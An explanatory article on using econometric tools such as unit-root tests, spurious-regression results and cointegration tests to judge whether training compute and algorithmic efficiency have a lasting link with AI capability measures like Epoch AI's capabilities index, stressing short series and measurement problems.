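# Estimating long-run links between compute, algorithmic progress and AI capability from short time series

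## Three growing series and what a long-run link means

Researchers who study the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) track three quantities over time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when the same level takes half the compute. Capability is performance on a stated scale, such as an index that combines many standard tests or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

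Compute, algorithmic progress and AI capability have all grown fast for little more than a decade. An annual series has only ten to fifteen points for that period, or perhaps thirty if it includes the slower years before. Economists have worked for half a century on methods for telling whether growing series have a lasting relation or just happen to be growing at the same time. These methods are the obvious ones to try on AI, although economists developed them mostly on longer series.

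Forecasters want this relation because they can project training compute from chip prices and budgets, but people ask them what the models will be able to do. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, argues that even if compute is the main driver of progress, forecasting when AI will automate a task requires some map from training compute to performance. The essay also raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that algorithmic efficiency itself follows hardware, because some algorithms may start to work only at large scale and the search for better ones may take experiments that use a lot of compute. If so, a slowdown in compute would hold back capability both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

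Much also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and estimates vary widely. A later newsletter essay from Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from a factor of 1.1 to 300 per year. Its author's best guess, for all training including the stages after the main run, is a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

### The working equation

A simple equation ties the three series together:

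C = a + k(ln T + ln A)

C is capability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The natural logarithm, ln, turns growth at a constant percentage rate into a straight line. The constant a only sets the starting level of the scale. The compute slope, k, is the rise in capability for each unit rise in ln T with algorithms held fixed. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, doubling training compute adds about 0.69k to capability, and a tenfold increase adds about 2.3k. On an index where k is 5 points, ten times the compute would add about 11.5 points.

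The sum ln T + ln A equals ln(A × T), and A × T is effective compute. The same k applies to both terms because researchers define efficiency so that doubling it should improve performance as much as doubling the training operations. If a capability measure grows by a roughly constant percentage, as the time horizon has, its logarithm replaces C on the left.

The equation assumes that a better algorithm cuts the compute needed to reach any given capability by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI points to experiments in which the factor varied. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. When the gain depends on scale, A has no single value, and the equation is at best an approximation over a limited range of compute.

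The equation also describes a long-run relationship between levels, so it need not hold exactly in any one year. A model may do better or worse than its effective compute would suggest, but the equation implies that such departures do not last. Whether data can support that claim depends on how the series grow.

### Two kinds of steady growth

Suppose the logarithm of training compute rises by 1.4 a year on average, which is about a fourfold rise in compute each year. There are two simple ways this could come about. In one, compute follows a fixed line and each year's shock moves it off the line for that year only:

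ln T(t) = 1.4t + e(t)

In the other, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

ln T(t) = ln T(t − 1) + 1.4 + e(t)

Statisticians call the second process a random walk with drift. The 1.4 is the drift, and every past shock stays in the total. The table shows both processes starting at zero and receiving the same five invented shocks.

| Year | Shock | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift |
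|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | +0.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.2. A straight line fitted to the first, which has a real linear trend, has a slope of 1.39 and an R² (the share of a series' variation that the line accounts for) of 0.990. A line fitted to the second, which is a random walk, has a slope of 1.41 and an R² of 0.997, so the random walk happens to lie closer to a straight line.

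The two series can behave quite differently after year 5. Suppose a chip shortage in year 6 halves training compute, a shock of −0.7. On the fixed trend, the loss is gone by year 7. In the random walk, every later value is 0.7 lower than it would have been, which at this growth rate is a permanent delay of half a year. Forecast errors also differ. If a typical shock is 0.2, a forecast from the fixed trend is typically off by 0.2 no matter how far ahead it is. Nine years ahead, the random walk has accumulated nine shocks, and its typical forecast error is 0.6, a factor of 1.8 in compute.

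A series is stationary, or I(0), if it keeps returning to a fixed mean with a stable variance. It is trend-stationary if it keeps returning to a fixed straight line, as the first process does. The second process has a unit root, which means its shocks never fade. Differencing it once (taking year-to-year changes) gives a stationary series, so it is called I(1), or integrated of order one. The term "unit root" refers to the case ρ = 1 in the equation y(t) = ρy(t − 1) + e(t), where ρ is the fraction of each shock that survives into the next year. If ρ is 0.9, the series is stationary, but 35% of a shock remains after ten years, which is as long as some AI series run.

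The resemblance in the table reflects a general result. Campbell and Perron (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, a guide to unit roots for macroeconomists, state that a unit-root process can approximate any trend-stationary one as closely as one likes in a finite sample. Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, shows why. Adding a random walk to any trend-stationary series produces a series with a unit root, but if the random walk's shocks are small enough, nobody could tell the two series apart in a sample of fixed length. Theory does not settle in advance which kind of process a series follows, either. Phillips, in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics*, remarks that theory gives economists little guidance about where trends come from, and even less about how to write them down. Theories of AI progress do not seem to offer more.

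### Spurious regression

Series that drift can look related even when they are unrelated. The British statistician Udny Yule called this nonsense correlation in 1926. Using yearly data from 1866 to 1911, he found a correlation above 0.95 between the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the mortality rate.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often a standard regression test reports a relation between two unrelated series. They generated two random walks of 50 steps each, with independent shocks and no drift, so neither series affected the other. They then regressed one on the other, fitting a straight line to predict the first series from the second, and applied the usual test of whether the slope differs from zero. They repeated this 100 times. A sound test at the 5% level should report a relation in about 5 of 100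 such runs, but this one did so in about three quarters of them. The t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its estimated standard error, should average about 0.8 in absolute size when there is no relation, but it averaged 4.5. They calculated that the 5% threshold for the t-statistic would have to be 11.2, instead of the textbook value of about 2.

In a second experiment, they predicted one random walk from up to five others, all independent of each other, and then did the same with the year-to-year changes.

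| Number of unrelated predictors | Relation reported, levels | Average corrected R², levels | Average Durbin–Watson, levels | Relation reported, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 0.46 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 0.55 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.88 | 6% |

The corrected R² adjusts for the number of predictors, but it still rises as irrelevant ones are added. The Durbin–Watson statistic checks whether the fitted line's errors are correlated from one year to the next. It is near 2 when they are uncorrelated and near 0 when each error resembles the one before. Granger and Newbold treat a high R² with a low Durbin–Watson value as a sign that the equation is wrong. When the regressions use changes in the series rather than their levels, the false relations largely disappear. The results then scatter around 5% by about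 as much as chance would produce in only 100 runs.

They also show that the expected R² between two unrelated series is 0.47 with 20 observations and ρ at 0.9 in both, even though neither series has a unit root. They cite a real regression, on data about as long as many AI series, that explained British consumption from 1947 to 1962 by autonomous expenditure and the money stock. Its corrected R² was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes.

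Adding more years of data makes the problem worse. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that the t-statistic has no stable limiting distribution and grows without limit as the sample gets longer. A rough calculation shows why. Let n be the number of observations. A random walk wanders further the longer it runs, so the predictor's sum of squares grows like n², and so does the sum of products of the two series. The slope is the ratio of these sums, so it stays about the same size instead of shrinking to its true value of zero. The errors around the line also wander, so their variance grows like n. The usual standard error is the square root of the ratio of that variance to the predictor's sum of squares, so it shrinks like √(n/n²) = 1/√n. The t-statistic is the slope divided by this standard error, so it grows like √n and would double with four times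 as many years.

Using a different measure of association does not solve the problem. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) also warns that the ordinary correlation coefficient cannot be used to test whether two random walks are independent. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) examines distance correlation, which is designed to detect curved as well as straight-line relations. It cites simulations of 1,000 pairs of independent random walks, each 500 steps long, in which the distance correlation was also substantial.

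For series that resemble random walks, Granger and Newbold recommended working with changes, or at least fitting the model both ways and considering the results together. A regression on changes tests whether capability grows quickly in the same years as compute, but it leaves out the levels, so it misses the long-run relation the forecaster wants to estimate.

### Cointegration and error correction

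Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, set out the condition under which a relation in levels is real. If two series each have a unit root, almost any weighted combination of them has one too, because it still contains the accumulated shocks of both. Sometimes, though, the accumulated shocks cancel under one particular weighting, and the combination is stationary, so it keeps returning to the same mean. The two series are then cointegrated, even though each wanders without limit.

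For the working equation the gap is

z(t) = C(t) − a − k(ln T(t) + ln A(t))

and cointegration means that z is stationary although capability and effective compute are not. In a spurious regression the corresponding gap is itself a random walk, which is why the Durbin–Watson values in the table are so low.

Something has to bring the series back together, and an error-correction model describes it. In such a model, this year's change depends partly on last year's gap:

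C(t) − C(t − 1) = −λz(t − 1) + short-run effects + a new shock

If λ is 0.3 and a model is 10 index points above the long-run relation, the gap would, other things equal, shrink by 3 points in the next year, to 7, and then to 4.9 a year later. Engle and Granger prove that cointegrated series always have an error-correction form, and that series that follow an error-correction model with a long-run relation of this kind are cointegrated. A model in changes alone is therefore misspecified for cointegrated series, because it omits the gap.

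Common sense is an unreliable guide to which pairs are cointegrated. In their examples, consumption and income are cointegrated, and so are short and long interest rates, but wages and prices are not. Total output in money terms is cointegrated with one measure of the money stock but not with three others.

Cointegration also doesn't establish the direction of causation. In the equation above, capability adjusts to close the gap, but compute could adjust instead. If models turn out better than their training compute would suggest, investors may pay for larger training runs, and the gap closes because T catches up. The gap would be stationary in either case. Predicting the effect of a cut in compute requires knowing which of the two adjusts.

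### Any two exponentials fit a power law

Random walks without drift are in one respect a mild case, because they have no common direction. Compute and capability have both gone up nearly every year, and for series like that a close fit is a matter of algebra. Let compute grow at the constant rate g and capability at the constant rate h:

T = T₀e^(gt) and C = C₀e^(ht)

The first equation gives the date as a function of compute, t = ln(T/T₀)/g. Putting this into the second gives

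C = C₀(T/T₀)^(h/g)

so capability is exactly proportional to T^(h/g). Nothing in the derivation says that compute affects capability. Any two quantities that grow at constant rates obey such a law, with an exponent that is just the ratio of the two rates. The same holds for an index that rises by a fixed number of points a year: it is an exact straight line in ln T, with a slope equal to the yearly gain divided by g.

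*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) studies the total stock of computing power, not the compute of single training runs. It finds that this stock doubles roughly every two years, while AI papers and patents double every ten. Research output is therefore proportional to computing power to the power 2/10, or 0.2. But so is a bank deposit at 7.2% interest, because it also doubles in ten years. The machine-learning benchmarks in the study double every 2.5 to 3 years, which gives an exponent between about 0.67 and 0.8 for the same computing power.

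Douglas and Verstyuk model output as proportional to compute to the power 0.2 times the number of researchers to the power 0.8. They take the 0.2 from national accounts, where it is the share of research organisations' value added that does not go to wages, and fit only the overall level of each curve. The R² is 0.66 for image classification (12 observations), 0.71 for language modelling (9) and 0.93 for patents (25). An exponent from an independent source that roughly fits the growth rates is some evidence for the model, and stronger evidence than an exponent chosen to make the curves match. The R² values add much less, since any smooth curve with about the right growth rate would score well against a series that mostly goes up. Douglas and Verstyuk themselves call several decades of autocorrelated annual data a small sample.

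To see where evidence of a link could come from, split each series into its trend and its departures from trend. Write ln T = gt + S and ln C = ht + R, leaving out constants, where S and R hold the effects of all shocks so far. Now subtract h/g times the first from the second:

ln C − (h/g) ln T = R − (h/g)S

The trends have cancelled, as they always do with that weight. If S and R are random walks, the right-hand side wanders unless a real link keeps it stationary. But if both series are trend-stationary, S and R are temporary, so the right-hand side is stationary whether or not the series are linked. Engle and Granger note that a stationary gap has no special meaning for series that are already stationary. A researcher who mistakes two trend-stationary series for random walks, which can look the same on a chart, could therefore find a steady gap between compute and capability and read it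 as cointegration.

A high R² between compute and capability is therefore not yet evidence that one depends on the other, because it mainly reflects their trends, which would fit each other whatever the cause. Evidence of a link would be capability running above its own trend when compute ran above its trend, and staying there for as long as compute did. In the five-year example, a straight line in time accounts for at least 99% of the variation in each column, so any such evidence would have to come from the remaining 1% or less.

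## How the yearly series are built and what they leave out

Errors in the data matter a great deal if evidence of a link has to come from small departures from two strong trends. In the five-year example, no value in either column was more than 0.3 away from a line rising by 1.4 a year. An error of a factor of two in estimated training compute changes ln T by 0.69, more than twice that distance.

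Errors of that size are easy to make because none of the three series is a direct measurement. Analysts estimate most training compute from partial disclosures. Epoch AI fits its capability index to many test scores. Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from the compute and capability series.

### Training compute

One standard way to estimate a model's training compute is to count operations. A language model has N parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learns from D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards, so

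T ≈ 6ND

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The other standard method multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak achieved in practice. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of peak, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations.

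Both methods need numbers that only the developer has. Companies that let anyone download their models often publish these numbers, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter or token counts for their leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a forum announcement with replies to readers, says compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The compute series is therefore weakest for the models at the top of the capability series. In Epoch AI's data, all four models that set a new capability record in the first half of 2026 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Test results are patchier for small models.

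In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The examples here use the low end of that range, which is about 1.4 a year in natural log units. Extending the trend through 2026 requires guessing how much compute the largest training runs used or using a substitute for that figure.

Company spending is one substitute. Epoch AI's *Publications*, a list of its recent work, puts the growth of compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, work from electricity use and estimate that the total computing output of AI chips in the United States roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. These totals also include computing for experiments and for answering users. Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half goes to research and training, because there are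 hardly any data on the split. If the training share fell from 50% to 40% in a year, assuming a constant share would overstate that year's growth in ln T by 0.22, about as much as a typical shock in the example.

An analyst could also fill the gap in the compute series by assigning the closed model the amount of compute that earlier models with similar test scores needed. That value is a transformed capability score, so any later regression of capability on compute would partly reflect the analyst's own assumption.

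Even a perfect figure for T would leave out some of the computing behind a model's performance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. These include letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, which adds nothing to T. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small model's T is low, but it benefits from the computing that went into the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, leave distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

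### How the capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Few benchmarks are useful for more than a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many of them into a single score per model. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who first applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

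score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, both at 145.4 on the index. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model must gain about 35 points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

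The fitting procedure looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common, but the 2023 model shares some tests with models from 2024, which share harder tests with models from 2025, and so on. These overlaps put every model on one scale without using release dates or compute figures.

The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The size of the compute slope k depends on this convention, and the zero of the scale has no meaning. The working equation uses C directly because taking the logarithm of the ECI would make the result depend on where Epoch AI put the zero.

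The index also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Overview* reported 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and its *Included benchmarks* reported 59 by September, with scores for 264 models. Because Epoch AI refits everything jointly, an old model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. A yearly series should therefore come from one edition of the index, since taking each year's value from that year's edition would mix changes in the models with changes in the index. Epoch AI also leaves out all models from before 2023 because it has too few scores for them.

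### The Bayesian revision

According to Epoch AI, the index moved to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026 to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and let readers compare models directly. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues drew error bars by shifting one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse. These bars show how sensitive the fit is, but not the probability that the true value lies within them.

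The Bayesian version starts from a wide range of possible capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and weights them by how well they account for the scores. The computation normally produces 4,000 draws, each a complete set of values for every model and benchmark. Epoch AI reports the average of a model's draws as its ECI, and the 5th to 95th percentile as a 90% credible interval. Counting the share of draws in which one model is ahead of another is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. A researcher who has the draws can also run the same time-series regression on each one to see how far the estimated link depends on errors in the index.

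Each benchmark now has its own noise level, σ. The standard deviation of a score around its expected value μ is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), so it shrinks near 0% and 100%. But the score also responds less to capability there, at a rate of αμ(1 − μ). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the uncertainty in capability from a single score:

2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

The uncertainty in a model's estimated capability is 2.3 times as large at an expected score of 95% as at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, uses a simpler calculation with constant noise and finds a bigger loss of precision. In that calculation, a model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, has an estimated capability of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a model that scores 95% has one of 176 ± 4.

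Unless harder benchmarks arrive quickly enough, measurement error will be largest at the frontier, where a yearly series takes its values. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page that compares that model with others, lists best scores of 100% on this tier of FrontierMath and 96% on ARC-AGI-2. Estimates at the old end of the scale are also imprecise. In data from before the revision, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, about nine points wide.

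The scores of the two anchor models have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes them by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two. If GPT-5, one of the anchors, did unusually well on the tests it took, the error shows up in the scores of all the other models. Epoch AI also calculates the intervals on the assumption that the logistic curve is correct and that one number can summarise a model. The intervals don't account for some developers tuning their models to particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI acknowledges may happen.

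### Why the index looks straight and the time horizon curves

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The time horizon has risen exponentially over the same period, so its curve gets steeper on an ordinary chart. The two trends are largely consistent despite their different shapes.

The formula for the ECI can be turned around to give

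ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each extra point on the index multiplies the odds by the same factor. On ARC-AGI, 10 extra points multiply the odds by e^2.1, or about 8. The time horizon is a plain length of time, so one has to take its logarithm before comparing the two.

Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relates the two measures fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every 4.3 months.

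The two measures are not fully independent, since Epoch AI includes the time horizons measured by METR, the research organisation that developed them, among the 59 components of the ECI. Agreement between them also does not show that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability, because the spacing between scores depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve could leave the ranking of models nearly unchanged but stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so that a straight trend might bend. The same problem affects the working equation, because a constant k has a meaning only on a given scale.

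### What happens when the series takes the best model of each year

Models come out on irregular dates, so a yearly series needs a rule for choosing one value per year. The usual rule takes the best score so far. If X(t) is the best new score in year t, the record is

R(t) = max(R(t − 1), X(t))

Applied to Epoch AI's data from before the revision, the rule gives these values:

| Year | Model holding the record | ECI | Change |
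|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | 126.2 | |
| 2024 | o1 (December) | 142.7 | +16.5 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December) | 155.1 | +12.4 |
| 2026, to early August | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | +7.4 |

The 2026 value is already out of date, since the best score on the GPT-5 mini page is 173. The earlier values depend heavily on exact release dates. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. If it had waited another fifteen days, the record for 2024 would have been 136.6, held by o1-mini. The yearly gains would then have been about 10 and 18 points instead of 16 and 12, so progress would have appeared to speed up rather than slow down.

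The series rises unevenly. The 17 improvements from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 total 36.3 points, of which two, o1-mini and o1, account for 12.7. These were among the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls GPT-4's time at the top a record run. It lasted 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points more, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Gemini 2.5 Pro held the top score for 16 days before o3 passed it.

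Standard tests for unit roots and cointegration usually assume that the shocks in a series average zero, have a fairly stable spread and are uncorrelated once the statistical model has accounted for past values. A running record does not fit these assumptions well. Its changes are never negative, and their size depends on how far the old record stood above the other models, so one very good model makes a run of zeros more likely. Errors also persist, because a record that luck puts two points too high stays in the series until another model beats it. Lucky scores are also more likely to become records, so the series tends to lie above the true best score.

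Suppose X is stationary, with good and bad years around a fixed mean. Its record R, the highest value so far, still never falls, so a shock that sets a new record raises R permanently even though it fades in X. A unit-root test on R would therefore partly test the rule for choosing models.

Releasing more models can raise the record even if the distribution of capabilities doesn't change. If that distribution were normal, the best of 10 models would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 would be 2.5 above it. AI capability has grown much more than this effect could explain, but the effect could still account for some of the small departures from trend that a test relies on.

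Another mismatch arises because the compute series uses the largest training run of each year, which may not produce the best model. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it described the model as its largest. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, five points below o1, which came out two months earlier. A regression on yearly records can therefore pair the compute of one model with the capability of another.

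### Published rates of algorithmic progress

Outsiders cannot observe the algorithmic efficiency of a closed model. A direct measurement would require training models with old and new algorithms at the same levels of compute and comparing the results, and few published experiments do this at large scale. Most estimates are based on comparisons of models that companies have already released. These estimates answer different questions, which is one reason they disagree so much.

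Some estimates measure catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to match a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. Others are meant to measure progress at the frontier, or how much algorithmic improvements add to what the leading models can do at a given level of compute. Frontier estimates depend on things nobody has observed, such as how well the algorithms of 2023 would have worked with the compute of 2025.

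Catch-up can easily be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train small models on the outputs of the model they want to match. The working equation needs the frontier rate, so using a catch-up rate would probably overstate how fast effective compute has grown for the leading models.

Ho and colleagues write capability as C = k ln T + b, where T is compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k from families of Llama models trained in the same way at different sizes, and calculate b for each other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rises by 0.297 a year on their scale. Their average k is 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. If they follow the models with the highest b instead, the factor is about 9.

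Catch-up can be estimated from models released from 2023 to 2025 by drawing a line, for each level of a capability index, through the lowest training compute that had reached that level by each date. With compute estimates from Epoch AI and the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the compute needed to reach a level falls by a median factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels judged most reliable is 57. Factors for single levels range from 2 to about 30,000 because each line runs through only two to eight models. Dropping two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44.

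| Estimate | Data | Definition | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate led by Anson Ho (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023, main training run | Fall in compute needed for fixed performance | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with record capability | Fall in compute implied by the rise in b | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with record b | Fall in compute implied by the rise in b | 9 (3 to 40) |
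| Epoch AI newsletter essay | Author's judgement of earlier estimates | All training, including later stages | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Catch-up, median of levels | Models of 2023–2025 | Fall in the lowest compute that reaches an index level | 16 |
| Catch-up, weighted average | Models of 2023–2025 | Fall in the lowest compute that reaches an index level | 57 |

The share of growth attributed to algorithms depends on the rate of algorithmic progress chosen. If compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in ln(A × T) when they improve by a factor of 3 a year, and 74% when they improve by a factor of 57.

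Korinek and McKelvey find that the price per token for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 35 a year, or about 16 after allowing for longer answers. This decline does not measure A, because cheaper chips contribute to it and changes in profit margins can too. It also concerns the price of running a model, whereas A concerns training one.

Developers could fill some of the gap from their own records. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. If developers published such figures together with the compute used in each run, outsiders would have a capability scale that does not depend on public benchmarks.

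### A relation that holds by construction

Suppose a researcher has yearly values for capability and training compute but none for algorithmic efficiency. The obvious step is to solve the working equation for the missing series:

ln A = (C − a)/k − ln T

The researcher then tests for a long-run relation between C, ln T and ln A, by checking whether z, the gap between capability and the level the working equation predicts, is stationary. Substituting the formula for ln A into that gap gives

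z = C − a − k ln T − (C − a) + k ln T = 0

The gap is zero in every year, whatever the data. It would still be zero if T were replaced with rainfall data or the researcher had chosen an implausible value for k. A regression of C on ln T and ln A would fit perfectly and return the assumed k as the coefficient on both. The regression only recovers an identity, so its perfect fit is not evidence for the working equation.

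With capability rising by 14 points a year and ln T by 1.4, different values of k give very different histories of algorithmic progress, and all of them fit:

| Assumed k | Yearly rise in ln A | Algorithmic factor per year | Gap z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 4.2 | 67 | 0 |

The factors in the table cover about the same range as the published estimates. Taking k from outside, as Ho and colleagues do with the Llama families, helps decide which row is closest to the truth. It doesn't make the relation testable, because the gap is zero in every row.

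Smoothing hides the identity without removing it. Call the inferred series x, and suppose the researcher replaces each year's value with the average of that year and its two neighbours. The gap is then k times the difference between x and its smoothed version, which works out as

z(t) = (k/3)[(x(t) − x(t − 1)) − (x(t + 1) − x(t))]

Only year-to-year changes in x remain. If x has a unit root, these changes are stationary, and so is the gap. With enough data, a cointegration test would then indicate a long-run relation, and again the procedure would have guaranteed that result.

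Many researchers would instead use a constant rate, such as a factor of 3 a year, which makes ln A a straight line with a slope of 1.1. The gap is no longer zero, but this A contains no information about whether algorithms improved faster in some years than in others. In a regression that includes a time trend, any constant rate gives the same fit, because the trend's coefficient adjusts to offset the difference.

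Inferred rates also appear in other datasets, where they are harder to recognise. Korinek and McKelvey use the earlier estimate of a threefold yearly gain to adjust the output of AI training for quality. This is reasonable for measuring the size of the AI economy, but anyone who regressed capability on the adjusted series would be using a rate that other researchers had inferred from model performance.

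The inferred A also includes any errors in the other two series. It can rise or fall because of extra computing at the time of answering, distillation, better training data, tuning to benchmarks or errors in T. Economists face the same problem with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by labour and capital. A jump in such a residual shows that something changed, but one needs other evidence to tell whether it was the algorithms.

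### How many yearly points there are

| Series | First year | Yearly points through 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 2010 | 17 at most | Closed models in the latest years |
| ECI | 2023 | 4, the last for a part-year | Few years, changing benchmarks |
| Time horizon | 2019 | 8 at most | Few models in the early years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | First year with both C and T | None independent of C and T | Inferred from the other two |

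A regression can use only the years covered by every series, so the long compute series helps little. Using the ECI leaves three complete years, too few to estimate even a straight line and its error with any confidence. Using the time horizon leaves up to eight. Older benchmarks can provide somewhat more observations on a single task. Douglas and Verstyuk, for example, used 12 for image classification.

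Quarterly values would give the ECI about fourteen points, but they would still cover less than four years. The series would also be more uneven, because the record did not change in the last three quarters of 2023 and then rose by 0.3, 3.5, 6.6 and 6.0 points in the four quarters of 2024. The index includes 264 models, but many belong to the same families or came out within weeks of each other, so they share the same algorithms and the same generation of chips. Comparing them can help to estimate k, but it cannot show whether capability returns to its long-run relation with compute after a shock, because that takes years of data.

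## Three tests for a long-run link: Engle–Granger, Johansen and bounds

Econometricians mostly use the Engle–Granger, Johansen or bounds test to check whether series return to a long-run relation after a shock. All three test the assumption that there is no such relation. Failing to reject that assumption doesn't prove that the series are unlinked, especially when there are few years of data.

### Engle–Granger: testing the residuals

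The researcher begins by regressing the levels:

C(t) = a + k₁ln T(t) + k₂ln A(t) + z(t)

The working equation implies that k₁ and k₂ are equal, but the regression doesn't force them to be. Its residuals are the estimated gaps between capability and the long-run relation. The researcher tests them for a unit root, which would mean that the series are not cointegrated:

z(t) − z(t − 1) = −λz(t − 1) + e(t)

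As in the error-correction model, λ is the fraction of the gap that closes in a year, and a unit root means that λ is zero. The Dickey–Fuller test statistic is the estimate of λ divided by its standard error, and a large value is evidence of cointegration. The augmented version of the test adds past changes in the residuals to the right-hand side, so that the remaining errors are uncorrelated from one year to the next.

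The Engle–Granger test begins with a regression in levels, although Granger himself had shown how badly such regressions can mislead. Engle and Granger agree that its standard errors are misleading, but they show that its coefficients are good estimates if the series are cointegrated. As the sample lengthens, the variance of every combination of the series grows without limit, except for the cointegrated one. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the residual variance, so it ends up close to the right ones. The estimation error shrinks like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, so four times as many years cut it to a quarter rather than a half. This result applies to long samples, and Engle and Granger cite simulations in which the bias in short ones may be important. Regressing changes on changes might seem safer, but in their example it doesn't recover the long-run coefficient even with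 unlimited data.

Least squares chooses weights that make the residuals look as stable as possible, even when the series are unrelated, so the ordinary Dickey–Fuller thresholds would indicate cointegration too often. Engle and Granger calculated new thresholds by simulating 10,000 pairs of unrelated series with 100 observations each. At the 5% level, the augmented test needs a statistic of 3.17, compared with about 2.86 for a long series that the researcher observes directly. These thresholds apply only to pairs. A regression on both compute and algorithmic efficiency needs a higher threshold because least squares has an extra weight to adjust.

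Engle and Granger compared seven tests and recommended the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, mainly because its threshold stayed at 3.17 when they changed how shocks carried over from one period to the next. The same change lowered the threshold for a test based on the Durbin–Watson statistic from 0.386 to 0.282, and a researcher with real data would not know which value to use.

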